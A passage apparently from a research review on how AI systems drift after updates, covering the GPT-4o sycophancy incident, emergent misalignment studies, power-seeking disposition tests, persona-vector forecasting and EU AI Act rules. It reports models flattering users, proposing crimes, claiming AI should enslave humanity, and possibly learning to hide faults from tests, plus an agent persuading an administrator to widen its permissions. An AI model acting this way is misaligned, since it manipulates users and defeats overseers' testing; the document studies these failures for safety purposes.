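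That condition is easy to meet in chess, where a program can only output legal moves. It is much harder to meet for an agent that can write code and send messages, because nobody can list everything the agent might achieve by doing so. Yampolskiy quotes an argument from Arbital that human psychology is especially hard to bound, since ways of exploiting it have often surprised people. For instance, the company's engineers can check that the agent's account has no power to delete backups, but the agent might persuade an administrator to change its permissions. To promise that the backups will survive, the engineers would also have to predict what the administrator will do.

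## What changes when a system keeps learning after release?

Both an agent's permissions and the model that runs it can change after engineers have checked them. If a bank retrains its credit model in June, an applicant refused in May may no longer be able to use the bank's explanation to work out what to fix. An assessor trained on the old model's successes and failures may also make poor forecasts about the new one. How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what changed.

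### Five kinds of change

Some systems adjust their weights during use, as new data arrives. A more cautious approach is to retrain a system at intervals and release each result as a new version. When a company uses a model over the internet, the provider may update it without changing its name. Customers can also fine-tune a copy of a model on their own data. An assistant can keep a memory, such as a file of notes about a user, and add the relevant notes to later prompts, which changes its answers but not its weights.

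| Kind of change | Do old traces still apply? | Do old test results still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Live learning | Only to the weights at that moment, which the operator must have saved | They start to go out of date at once |
| Periodic retraining | To the version that produced the output | Only until the next version |
| Silent update by the provider | Perhaps, but the customer can't tell | Perhaps, but the customer can't tell |
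| Fine-tuning by a customer | To the original model, not necessarily to the copy | The provider's tests don't cover the copy |
| Stored memory | Yes, if the trace counts the notes as input | Only for memories like those in the tests |

Stored memory is the easiest of these to investigate. An investigator can treat each note as an input feature, delete it and see whether the answer changes, if the records show what the notes contained at the time. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) adds that an operator can correct or delete a note without retraining the model. Undoing a change to the weights is harder, because one update can affect many unrelated answers.

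Silent updates are the worst kind for customers, who may not know that anything has changed. A system's behaviour can also change while the model's weights stay the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three bugs that affected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, including routing errors in up to 16 percent of requests and a fault that put stray characters into answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

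### How much has changed?

Abbas and colleagues measure behavioural drift as the share of requests on which two versions give different outcomes:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_x\bigl[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\bigr].$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$, such as approving a loan, refusing it or passing the case to a person. The operator estimates the share by running both versions on a fixed set of test requests.

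Suppose the bank tests two versions of its model on 1,000 past loans, and knows which borrowers repaid. Each version either approves or refuses each application:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

Both versions are right 90 percent of the time, so a report on average accuracy would show no change. But 100 of the 1,000 applicants get a different decision, a drift of 10 percent. Based on the two accuracy figures alone, the drift could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent, depending on how many mistakes the two versions share.

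Half of the changed decisions here are corrections, so drift isn't bad in itself. Engineers call the other half negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They matter most to people who relied on the old behaviour. A broker who had learned which applications the bank approves would now be wrong about one in ten of them.

Old traces may no longer hold even when drift is zero. Abbas and colleagues point out that the drift statistic misses changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. It would also miss a change in the reason for a refusal, because models that make the same predictions can rely on different features.

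Randomness can make an unchanged system seem to have changed, because a system that samples its answers can answer the same question differently each time. In an early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. They also put the same questions to the same version again, and the answers differed 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time, according to Kaplan. If a system's answers differ on 7 percent of repeated requests, most of a measured drift of 10 percent may be noise.

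The study's best-known result was that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent, which Chishti and colleagues cite as evidence of drift. The fall shows that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but not that it became worse at programming, because even correct code won't run directly if the model surrounds it with explanations or formatting marks. The change still mattered to anyone whose software ran the model's output unedited.

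### Updating a driving system

Developers retrain a system because they expect the new version to be better. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Continual Drive* with two planners, programs that choose a self-driving car's path. They fine-tuned each planner on seven groups of recorded traffic scenes, one group after another, as a developer might when new data comes in. Across 24 runs, they tried four update methods, two of them designed to protect earlier skills, and varied the random seed and the order of the groups.

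The open-loop test compared the planner's intended path with the path the human driver took. In the closed-loop test, a simulator carried out the plan and the planner had to continue from wherever the car ended up, so small errors could build up.

No updating method measurably improved on the original planner in closed-loop tests. The researchers calculated 96 confidence intervals for the change, covering 24 runs, two scores and two kinds of simulated traffic, and none lay wholly above zero. The open-loop test was misleading for one planner, PlanTF. The updated version scored higher on it than the original in 6 of 12 runs, but scored lower in closed loop in all 12.

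The main closed-loop test had only 64 scenes, too few to detect small improvements reliably. But the researchers also ran eight of the updated planners on 720 scenes, and all eight scored below the originals. It is less clear how far the result extends to real fleets, because Li, Mao and colleagues imitated a stream of new data by regrouping existing recordings and had trained the original PlanTF themselves. A company with more varied data or a better training recipe might do better.

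The driving tests also include a real case of drift in which the overall pass rate barely changed. The researchers compared PlanTF's closed-loop results on each group of scenes just after training on that group with its results at the end of the run. Of 576 comparisons, 116 went from pass to fail and 117 went from fail to pass, a drift of about 40 percent. Some of this was probably chance, because two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenes.

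The order of the updates could matter more than the seed. When the researchers updated the second planner without protection, one group of scenes, labelled "stationary", made it drive much worse. When this group came last, the planner's closed-loop score fell from 0.82 to 0.32. When it came first, later updates reversed most of the loss and the planner finished at 0.78. A developer who knew what data was coming, but not in what order, could not have predicted how well the planner would drive after the updates.

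### The GPT-4o update

Li, Mao and colleagues knew what to test for, but OpenAI's tests didn't cover the main fault in an update the company released in April 2025. The update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

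According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

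The new model generally did well on automated tests before release, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. This was weak reassurance, because people who enjoy agreement tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, so the trial shared a bias with the new training reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

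Measuring drift would have helped only a little. Running the old and new versions on the same prompts might have shown that many answers had changed, but someone would still have had to notice what the changes had in common. Memory makes such problems harder to find, because a tester with an empty memory would not have seen the cases where a user's stored memory made sycophancy worse. OpenAI had seen such cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

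### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can have effects far from its purpose. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code written in response to programming requests. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Secure code didn't have the same effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational.

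Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by training models on bad advice in several fields. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers in a health advice dataset were subtly wrong, but with code, three-quarters of the training data had to be bad.

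Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four open models. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17 and 35 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 percent after training on good advice. Fine-tuning on insecure code seems to have a smaller effect on open models. In Dickson's study of nine open models, which Kaplan cites, it raised the rate only from 0.07 to 0.68 percent. Eight questions are a narrow test, so none of these rates is a reliable forecast for other questions.

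Wang and colleagues explain the effect through "persona" features. During its original training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad advice more likely, which reduces error on the fine-tuning data, but it also makes the model behave badly elsewhere. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and found a feature that activates on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned.

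Vetter and colleagues got similar results in the open models. Strengthening one feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning had. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. Fine-tuning models on human-written web pages that strongly activated features like the first one did not reliably cause misalignment, but it did when a language model had rewritten the same material as questions and answers. So villains in the training text do not fully explain the misalignment.

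*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival account, in which fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training instead of teaching it something new. This fits Vetter and colleagues' finding that features for refusal and for the assistant's identity weakened. It fits less well with an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a version of GPT-4o never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, although it had much less safety training to lose. Both processes may contribute to misalignment.

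A third line of work concerns why the model learns a general habit when a narrow one would fit the data. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Soligo and colleagues that training finds general misalignment more easily than "write insecure code and otherwise behave normally", and that the general solution has lower error and is more stable.

Reddy and colleagues also tried to trace the harmful answers back to the training data. They compared the gradient of each training example, meaning the change in weights that it would cause, with the gradients of the harmful answers. This resembles an influence function without the matrix of second derivatives. In a fine-tuned Mistral model, a random insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a random secure one 86.5 percent of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4 percent, compared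 with 50 percent by chance. The method found a link in both models, but it requires harmful answers that the model has already given, so it could not have been used to predict them.

### Measuring drift in a model's dispositions

Tests can miss a change because they measure the wrong things, as at OpenAI, or because they are too imprecise. To deal with imprecision, Kaplan borrowed the procedure for checking a laboratory scale, which is to weigh the same object twice and then weigh known weights. Kaplan wanted to measure a model's dispositions, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests or to accept being shut down.

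The main test has 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would take more resources, access or influence than its task requires. Another model labels each answer as aligned or not. Kaplan defines drift as the change in the share of aligned answers, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. The test would therefore miss the kind of hidden drift that occurred in the driving experiments.

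To find the noise floor, Kaplan ran each version twice and compared the two sets of answers. The true difference was zero, but the measured one was typically about 3 percentage points. With this noise, the test can usually detect a drift of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gives aligned answers, and of 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers vary more. Many published comparisons report much smaller changes. Kaplan calculated that telling a misalignment rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

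For known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The table compares each resulting model with the same model fine-tuned on correct answers only.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
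| Drift with reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal "power-seeking" reading (share of full shift) | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

When the model could reason before answering, three-quarters of its training data could be harmful without any detectable effect. With reasoning switched off, the same weights produced aligned answers at a rate 30 points lower. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, usually cut off before the model had finished, hid about four-fifths of the drift at that proportion of harmful data. One possible reason is that the training answers contained no reasoning, so the fine-tuning mainly changed how the model answers directly. Kaplan has not yet tested this by including reasoning in the training data.

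This is a practical problem because companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. A model could pass its safety tests and then fail them when its reasoning setting changes, even though its weights stay the same. Kaplan recommends testing models with and without full reasoning.

Harmful material had much less effect when Kaplan put it in the prompt, where stored memories would also go. Adding a hundred harmful medical exchanges changed the unmodified model's score by less than 1 point, although the model ran out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 test questions. Reasoning was on throughout, which may have hidden some of the effect. Vetter and colleagues cite other work in which examples in a prompt did cause emergent misalignment.

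Kaplan deliberately caused the drift in two small open models. The experiments show what such a test can detect, but not how much commercial models drift from one update to the next.

### Do internal features keep their meaning?

The last row of the table gives Kaplan's measurement of how far fine-tuning moved the model's activations along a direction associated with power-seeking. This measure rose steadily even while the answers with reasoning stayed the same, which suggests that internal features could give early warning. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that their persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while scores on the misalignment tests were still zero.

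Fine-tuning on correct advice alone shifted Kaplan's power-seeking reading about twice as much as adding harmful answers afterwards did, but did not make the model behave in a more power-seeking way. The reading evidently also responds to other effects of fine-tuning. This matters for tracing, which relies on the labels researchers gave to features. If an update changes what a feature responds to, a trace that uses the old label will be wrong.

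An early study, *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024), followed the features of a small code model as researchers fine-tuned it on another programming language or on stories. A feature counted as surviving if its activity had a correlation above 80 percent with that of some feature in the new model. Only 959 features, a minority, met this threshold. But the researchers used a separate autoencoder for each model, and two autoencoders can find partly different features even in the same model, so some of the missing features may still have been there.

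Later work suggests that fine-tuning mostly reuses features a model already has. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Feature Drift* that tracking changes in existing features may explain more than searching for new ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that fine-tuning for reasoning repurposed some features and suppressed others. An old list of features may therefore remain useful after fine-tuning, but repurposed features may need new labels.

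Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the average activity of only 7 to 27 percent of features. This is weak evidence that the other features were stable, because the study used 44 prompts and many of those features may never have been active on them. A feature's effect can also change while its average activity, which measures how much the model uses it, stays the same. The features whose activity changed most were not the ones with the strongest influence on misalignment, so an auditor can't safely recheck only the features that changed most.

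These experiments all involved fairly limited fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues caution that after longer training, an autoencoder made for the old version may no longer describe the new one well. They suggest crosscoders, which learn one set of features for both versions. Individual neurons are easier to match across versions because each keeps its place in the network, but their descriptions can also go out of date.

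The safest course is to repeat the original interventions on the new version. For example, after an update to the model that answered "Austin", researchers could replace the Texas features with the California ones again and see whether the answer still changes to "Sacramento". If it does, that step of the old trace probably still holds. If it doesn't, the model may have stopped using the step, or it may now represent Texas in some other way. Researchers can run this check only if someone has kept the old prompts, results and list of features.

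## Can a system keep learning and stay predictable?

Repeating the old checks after every update takes time and money, and the simplest way to avoid this is to stop updating the system. Whether that makes it more predictable depends partly on whether its environment also stays the same.

### The cases for locking and for adapting

Because a locked system doesn't change, testers can study it at length, list its failures and measure its performance before anyone relies on it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, point out that benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights. After an update, that evidence describes a system that is no longer in use. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, add that a safe model could drift into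 unsafe behaviour as it learns, for example if a malicious user feeds it bad data or new training erases its safety training.

The case for letting a system keep learning is that its test results go out of date even if it never changes. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding its actions), gives the example of a robot arm that repeats a seemingly constant task but loses accuracy as its joints wear. A system can also change its own surroundings, as when a recommender alters its users' tastes. Its owners' goals may change, or it may meet situations that its training never covered.

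Behdin and colleagues' main examples are commercial. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers as they type, learns from which suggestions they accept, and a new version can be in use and producing training data within two hours. This approach cut the number of suggestions by 21 percent and raised the acceptance rate by 28 percent. A ride-matching algorithm at Lyft that learned continuously from its results brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Learning from use can bring commercial gains, but these figures don't measure how much of the gain would remain if the companies retrained only once a month.

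Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that the argument applies only to systems with a trustworthy measure of success after release. But they seem too generous in counting click rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable measures. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings also came from real users, yet training on them helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. In response to the safety objection, Behdin and colleagues say that a fixed system either degrades unsafely or needs people to step in. That is true, but people who step in can at least test the next version before they release it.

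### Same answers or same performance

Loan applicants want a bank's approval rule to stay the same, while the bank wants a stable default rate. Suppose the bank's model approves applicants who earn more than £30,000, and 5 percent of them default. Prices then rise, and 8 percent of the people approved under the same rule default. If the bank keeps the rule, applicants can still predict its decisions, but the bank can no longer rely on a 5 percent default rate. If the model adapts by raising the threshold to £36,000, defaults may return to 5 percent, but someone who earns £33,000 and had counted on a loan will not get one.

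Giving the same answers means having no behavioural drift. With $g_t(x)$ again standing for version $t$'s answer to request $x$, keeping the same performance means that the share of right answers,

$$\Pr_{x \sim P_t}\bigl[g_t(x) = y_t(x)\bigr],$$

stays constant while the mix of requests $P_t$ and the right answers $y_t$ change. Locking guarantees the same answers, apart from any randomness. Adapting only aims at the same performance, and the driving planners that got worse with retraining show that it can miss.

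If the right answer to a request changes, no system can keep both its old answer and its accuracy on that request. A design that tries for both therefore has to change the answers that need changing and leave the others alone. Four approaches offer different kinds of assurance:

| Approach | Proved | Measured | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store new knowledge in a separate memory | Text that uses no changed entries gets the same output | Other text is affected less than by ordinary training | The model will stay stable over an unlimited run of updates |
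| Keep weight changes within the file's rounding error | The released file is always recoverable | Most earlier learning survives six updates | The process can repeat without limit |
| Test each update on fixed cases | Nothing about other cases | Results on those cases | The cases cover the failures that matter |
| Forecast an update's effects from internal features | Nothing | Some features give warning of some failures | Forecasts will catch failures nobody had in mind |

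### Storing new knowledge in a separate memory

Some recent language models have a large lookup table beside the main network. Each token, together with the one or two before it, selects a few rows of the table, and the model adds their contents to its internal state. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) tested whether a model could learn new tasks by changing only this table. Wu trained a Qwen model, whose table has 320 million rows, on seven tasks in turn. Each task was to inflect words in a language such as Northern Sami or Amharic.

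Wu compared this with two ways of using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a network. One was to train a new adapter for each task and merge it into the network, and the other was to keep training a single adapter. To measure side effects, Wu recorded the model's final internal state on general maths and code problems, stacked the results in a matrix $K$ and calculated

$$\frac{\|K_{\text{after}} - K_{\text{before}}\|}{\|K_{\text{before}}\|}.$$

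| Where the learning went | Shift on maths | Shift on code | Maths problems solved, of 128 (71 before) | Accuracy on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table only | 26% | 15% | 68 | 57% |
| New adapter for each task, merged | 64% | 35% | 94 | 69% |
| One shared adapter | 97% | 39% | 32 | 66% |

With the memory table, the shift on maths reached 25 percent after the first task and then stayed at about that level, because later updates largely cancelled earlier ones. With the shared adapter, the shift grew from 46 to 97 percent.

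The guarantee holds because the tokens alone determine which rows the model uses. If an update changes none of the rows used for a text, the model's output probabilities for that text stay exactly the same. An operator with a list of the changed rows can therefore work out which requests an update can't affect, without running the model. But the 26 percent shift shows that ordinary maths problems often use changed rows. Some share short phrases with the new tasks, and unrelated phrases can also be assigned the same row.

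The maths results show why consistency and performance need separate measures. With merged adapters, the model gained 24 correct answers and lost 1, so its score rose, but 25 results changed. With the memory table, 17 results changed and the score fell slightly. Many of the changes reflect whether the model stated its final answer in a form the marking software could read, so they are weaker evidence of its mathematical ability.

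With the memory table, the model was more stable but learned less. Just after training on Northern Sami, it got 13 of 64 test words right, compared with 31 or 32 with adapters. The new tasks also overwrote some of one another's rows, and by one measure the model forgot them as much as it did with the shared adapter. Wu still recommends the table for systems that must learn indefinitely, arguing that it protects the model's general abilities. Seven similar tasks in a single order are limited evidence for that.

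### Changing the weights but not the file

Liu and colleagues let the weights themselves change, within strict limits. Companies often compress a model for release by storing each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by a block of weights. Compression rounds the original weights, so many different values end up with the same code. If the neighbouring stored values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for example, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. "In-cell learning" uses this interval to store new knowledge:

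$$w = \hat{w} + M \tanh(u).$$

$\hat{w}$ is the stored value, $M$ is the distance to the nearer edge of the interval (minus a small margin), and $u$ is the quantity that training adjusts. Since $\tanh(u)$ lies between −1 and 1, $w$ can't leave the interval during training. Rounding the updated weights therefore reproduces the released file bit for bit.

A mathematical proof shows that no weight crosses its boundary, provided that the computer stores the weights precisely enough. In checks of up to 24 billion weights at a time, the only exceptions were one weight in each of two long runs. The update is a separate file, and deleting that file restores the original model.

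The guarantee covers the file but not the model's behaviour. The updated model learned 83 to 99 percent of a set of real facts, so some of its answers must have changed, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that tests of the release still apply to it. Over one series of updates, its score on a common-sense benchmark fell by 13.7 points. In-cell learning is therefore better for record traceability than for predictability. An investigator always knows which tested version the updated model is based on and can return to it.

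Each update also starts from where the last one left the weights, which usually leaves less room to move within the intervals. The operator can restore that room by rounding the weights again and issuing a new file. In two runs of six tasks, Liu and colleagues did this after every second task and kept retraining on samples of earlier material. The model retained at least 93 percent of what it had first learned from each earlier task. But its recall of each new task just after learning it fell from 76 to 38 percent over one run, and from 82 to 45 percent over the other.

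Liu and colleagues make an eight-step argument. They prove one step, support six with measurements, and leave open the last, which is that an operator can renew the file indefinitely. Over nine renewals, the scales shared by blocks of weights grew by a third, with no sign of levelling off.

### What stability costs

Both designs make a model more stable but reduce how well it learns. How much they reduce it depends on the kind of change the model has to learn from, according to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which compared eight updating methods on one model, Qwen3-8B.

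One method, a form of self-distillation, trains each new version of the model to stay close to the previous version's answers. When the researchers taught the model tool use, financial questions and biology in turn, this was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Another method, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, quickly improved the model's score on financial questions but lost nearly all of that gain when the researchers moved on to biology.

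The results were different when facts changed. The researchers took facts from monthly copies of Wikipedia and tested the model on both changed and unchanged ones. Self-distillation struggled with the changed facts. Holding a model close to its previous answers protects outdated answers along with valid ones, yet the score on unchanged facts also fell, from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. Rewriting the instructions gave the highest scores on changed facts, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Methods that compress new material into a small add-on preserved the unchanged facts best but learned almost nothing new.

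A reinforcement learning method performed best overall on the changed facts. But it did badly at predicting whether a company's shares would rise after its annual report, probably because success there is partly luck and the rewards often reinforced wrong answers. On that task, self-distillation's accuracy on future years rose to about 62 percent.

An operator therefore needs to know what kind of change to expect before choosing how stable to make the system. The comparison used one fairly small model with its reasoning turned off, so the ranking of methods may not hold for larger models.

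### Testing each update before adopting it

Developers can also update the model however they like and check the result. Chishti and colleagues propose that companies write down what they need from a model, test every new version against those requirements and reject any version that fails. Regulators can apply the same idea to medical devices by approving a plan for future changes. A company that uses a model to write software might require it to pass 95 percent of database tests, format its data correctly every time and commit no security violations. The company scores each category separately, so an improvement in one can't hide a failure in another.

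Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Database and login code stayed fairly stable between models, but formatting often broke, as when one model wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a sign of a silent update, but with so few runs it could also have been chance.

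Passing a small set of tests doesn't rule out a high failure rate. A model that fails 11 percent of requests still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 25 independent tests in a row. To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent with the same confidence, a company needs about 300 passes without a failure, on cases that resemble real requests. Chishti and colleagues leave open how to choose the cases, where to set the thresholds and how many runs to require.

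More test cases won't help if they all miss the fault, as OpenAI's did with sycophancy. Repeated use can also make a test less reliable. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Alignment Forecasting* that developers who keep retraining a model until it passes may overfit it to the tests, or even train it to hide its faults.

Lyft tested its new matching algorithm on more than a fixed set of cases. Before a full release, it switched back and forth between the old and new algorithms in live use and compared the results. This tests an update under real conditions, but any failure affects customers. It also requires a working copy of the old version, which a company using another provider's model may not have if the provider has already replaced it.

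### Forecasting an update from internal features

Before a new version exists to test, developers can observe how the old model's internal features respond to the training data. This is the most direct way feature traceability can serve predictability, because the response of a feature already linked to a type of behaviour may show what the next version will learn.

Anthropic researchers and their collaborators introduced a method for this in 2025, based on "persona vectors". A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. To find it, researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then subtract one set's average activations from the other's:

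$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{a}_{\text{no trait}}.$$

To screen a dataset $D$, they run its answers through the old model and measure how far the average activation lies along $v$, compared with a control set:

$$s(D) = \frac{(\bar{a}_D - \bar{a}_{\text{control}}) \cdot v}{\|v\|}.$$

A high score suggests that training on the data will strengthen the trait. The researchers found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how much the model showed the trait afterwards.

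Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested the method on a harder case, using data that was false but contained nothing harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to maths problems, then asked it unrelated questions. Its answers were misaligned 4 percent of the time after training on slightly wrong solutions and over 60 percent of the time after training on nonsensical ones. Before any training, the readings from the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism were higher for the more wrong datasets, so screening would have given useful warning in this case.

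The researchers then taught the model false versions of 12 news facts, using two datasets for each. One came from a model instructed to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the claim was true. The instructed version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the persona vectors gave similar readings for both. The vectors detected that the data was false but did not show how much misalignment it would cause. Ordinary content filters did worse, flagging at most 2.2 percent of the examples in any of these datasets.

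The more strongly the model still represented the true fact internally after learning to state the false one, the more misaligned it was. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether an updated model believes a new fact as well as repeats it. This check comes after training, so it can't replace a forecast. It could matter for any system that learns from the news, since real changes in the world also contradict what the model has learned. But the study tested only false claims, and true updates may be less harmful.

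Persona vectors also cover only the traits that researchers choose in advance, so a developer who hadn't thought of sycophancy would not have looked for it. The vectors may at least remain useful from one version of a model to the next. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors for four traits, including sycophancy, remained informative across several stages of training.

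Developers can use the vectors to prevent a change as well as to forecast it. In preventative steering, they add the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, so that training puts less pressure on the weights to strengthen the trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that this method only partly suppressed the trait and also changed how models responded to safety tests, usually but not always for the better. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) proposes adjusting the learning signal itself, so that training no longer favours a property nobody meant to reward, such as flattery when the signal comes from thumbs-up ratings.

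Forecasts don't have to use internal features. Chen and colleagues built a forecaster that predicts whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a given fault, such as deception. A language model first inspects the dataset and reports what might corrupt a model trained on it. The forecaster then combines four numbers: how strongly the data encourages the fault, how strongly it encourages misbehaviour in general, how often the fault has appeared in other fine-tuning runs, and how often the model already shows the fault.

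The forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80 on datasets it had not seen and unseen models that were all stronger than the ones it had learned from. The best language model asked directly for a forecast reached 0.65. On a test with equal numbers of cases where the fault increased and where it didn't, the forecaster was right 70 percent of the time, which is useful for deciding what to inspect but not for approving an update.

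Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspect conversations from a real training set. This usually reduced misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended conversations the improvement was within the margin of error. Several of the models are closed to outsiders, so they could not compare their forecaster on all of them with one that reads internal features. It is therefore still unclear how much more a developer gains from watching a model's features respond to the data than from having another model read the data carefully.

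## What do laws and official guidance require?

Developers can test an update or forecast its effects before releasing it, but some will do so only if the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, has the most detailed rules and covers both locked and adaptive systems.

The Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes the Act lists, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Lawmakers included credit because scores determine people's access to money and to essentials such as housing and electricity (their reasoning is reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 6 AI Act*). Most duties fall on the provider, who develops the system, and some fall on the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds a credit model and uses it under its own name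 is both provider and deployer.

| Provision | Main requirement | Closest concept |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Automatic logs | Record traceability |
| Article 13 | Information that helps deployers interpret outputs | Feature traceability, in part |
| Article 86 | An explanation for the person affected | Feature traceability, on one reading |
| Article 15 | Consistent accuracy and robustness | Predictable overall performance |
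| Articles 3(23) and 43(4) | A new assessment after major unplanned changes | Control of behavioural drift |

### Logs and instructions

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Its stated aim is "traceability of the functioning" of the system, but logs provide only record traceability, the same kind as in the EU's 2019 guidelines. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, but not for credit models. Logs for remote identification must include the time of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

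The logs may also be deleted before a dispute ends. Article 19 requires them to be kept for at least six months, although other laws can require banks to keep them longer.

Article 13 comes closer to requiring feature traceability. Providers must make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's technical means of explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose model has no such means may have little to describe. The article doesn't name an attribution method or require providers to test whether explanations are faithful to the model. A provider might therefore try to satisfy it with SHAP values, despite their known weaknesses.

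Article 13 also requires the instructions to state how accurate the system is likely to be and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect its accuracy. Suppose a provider knows that its model is right 90 percent of the time for employees but only 75 percent of the time for self-employed people, and says so in the instructions. A loan officer who reads this can tell beforehand which results need checking. The instructions go to the bank rather than the applicant, and the accuracy figures don't predict what the model will decide.

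### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86, applicants can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

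It is unclear whether the "main elements" include the features that the model relied on. A bank might reply that the model scored the application below the pass mark and that a loan officer confirmed the refusal. This describes the model's role but gives the applicant nothing to contest. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This reading is more convincing because Article 86 is in the part of the Act on remedies, but the wording is ambiguous.

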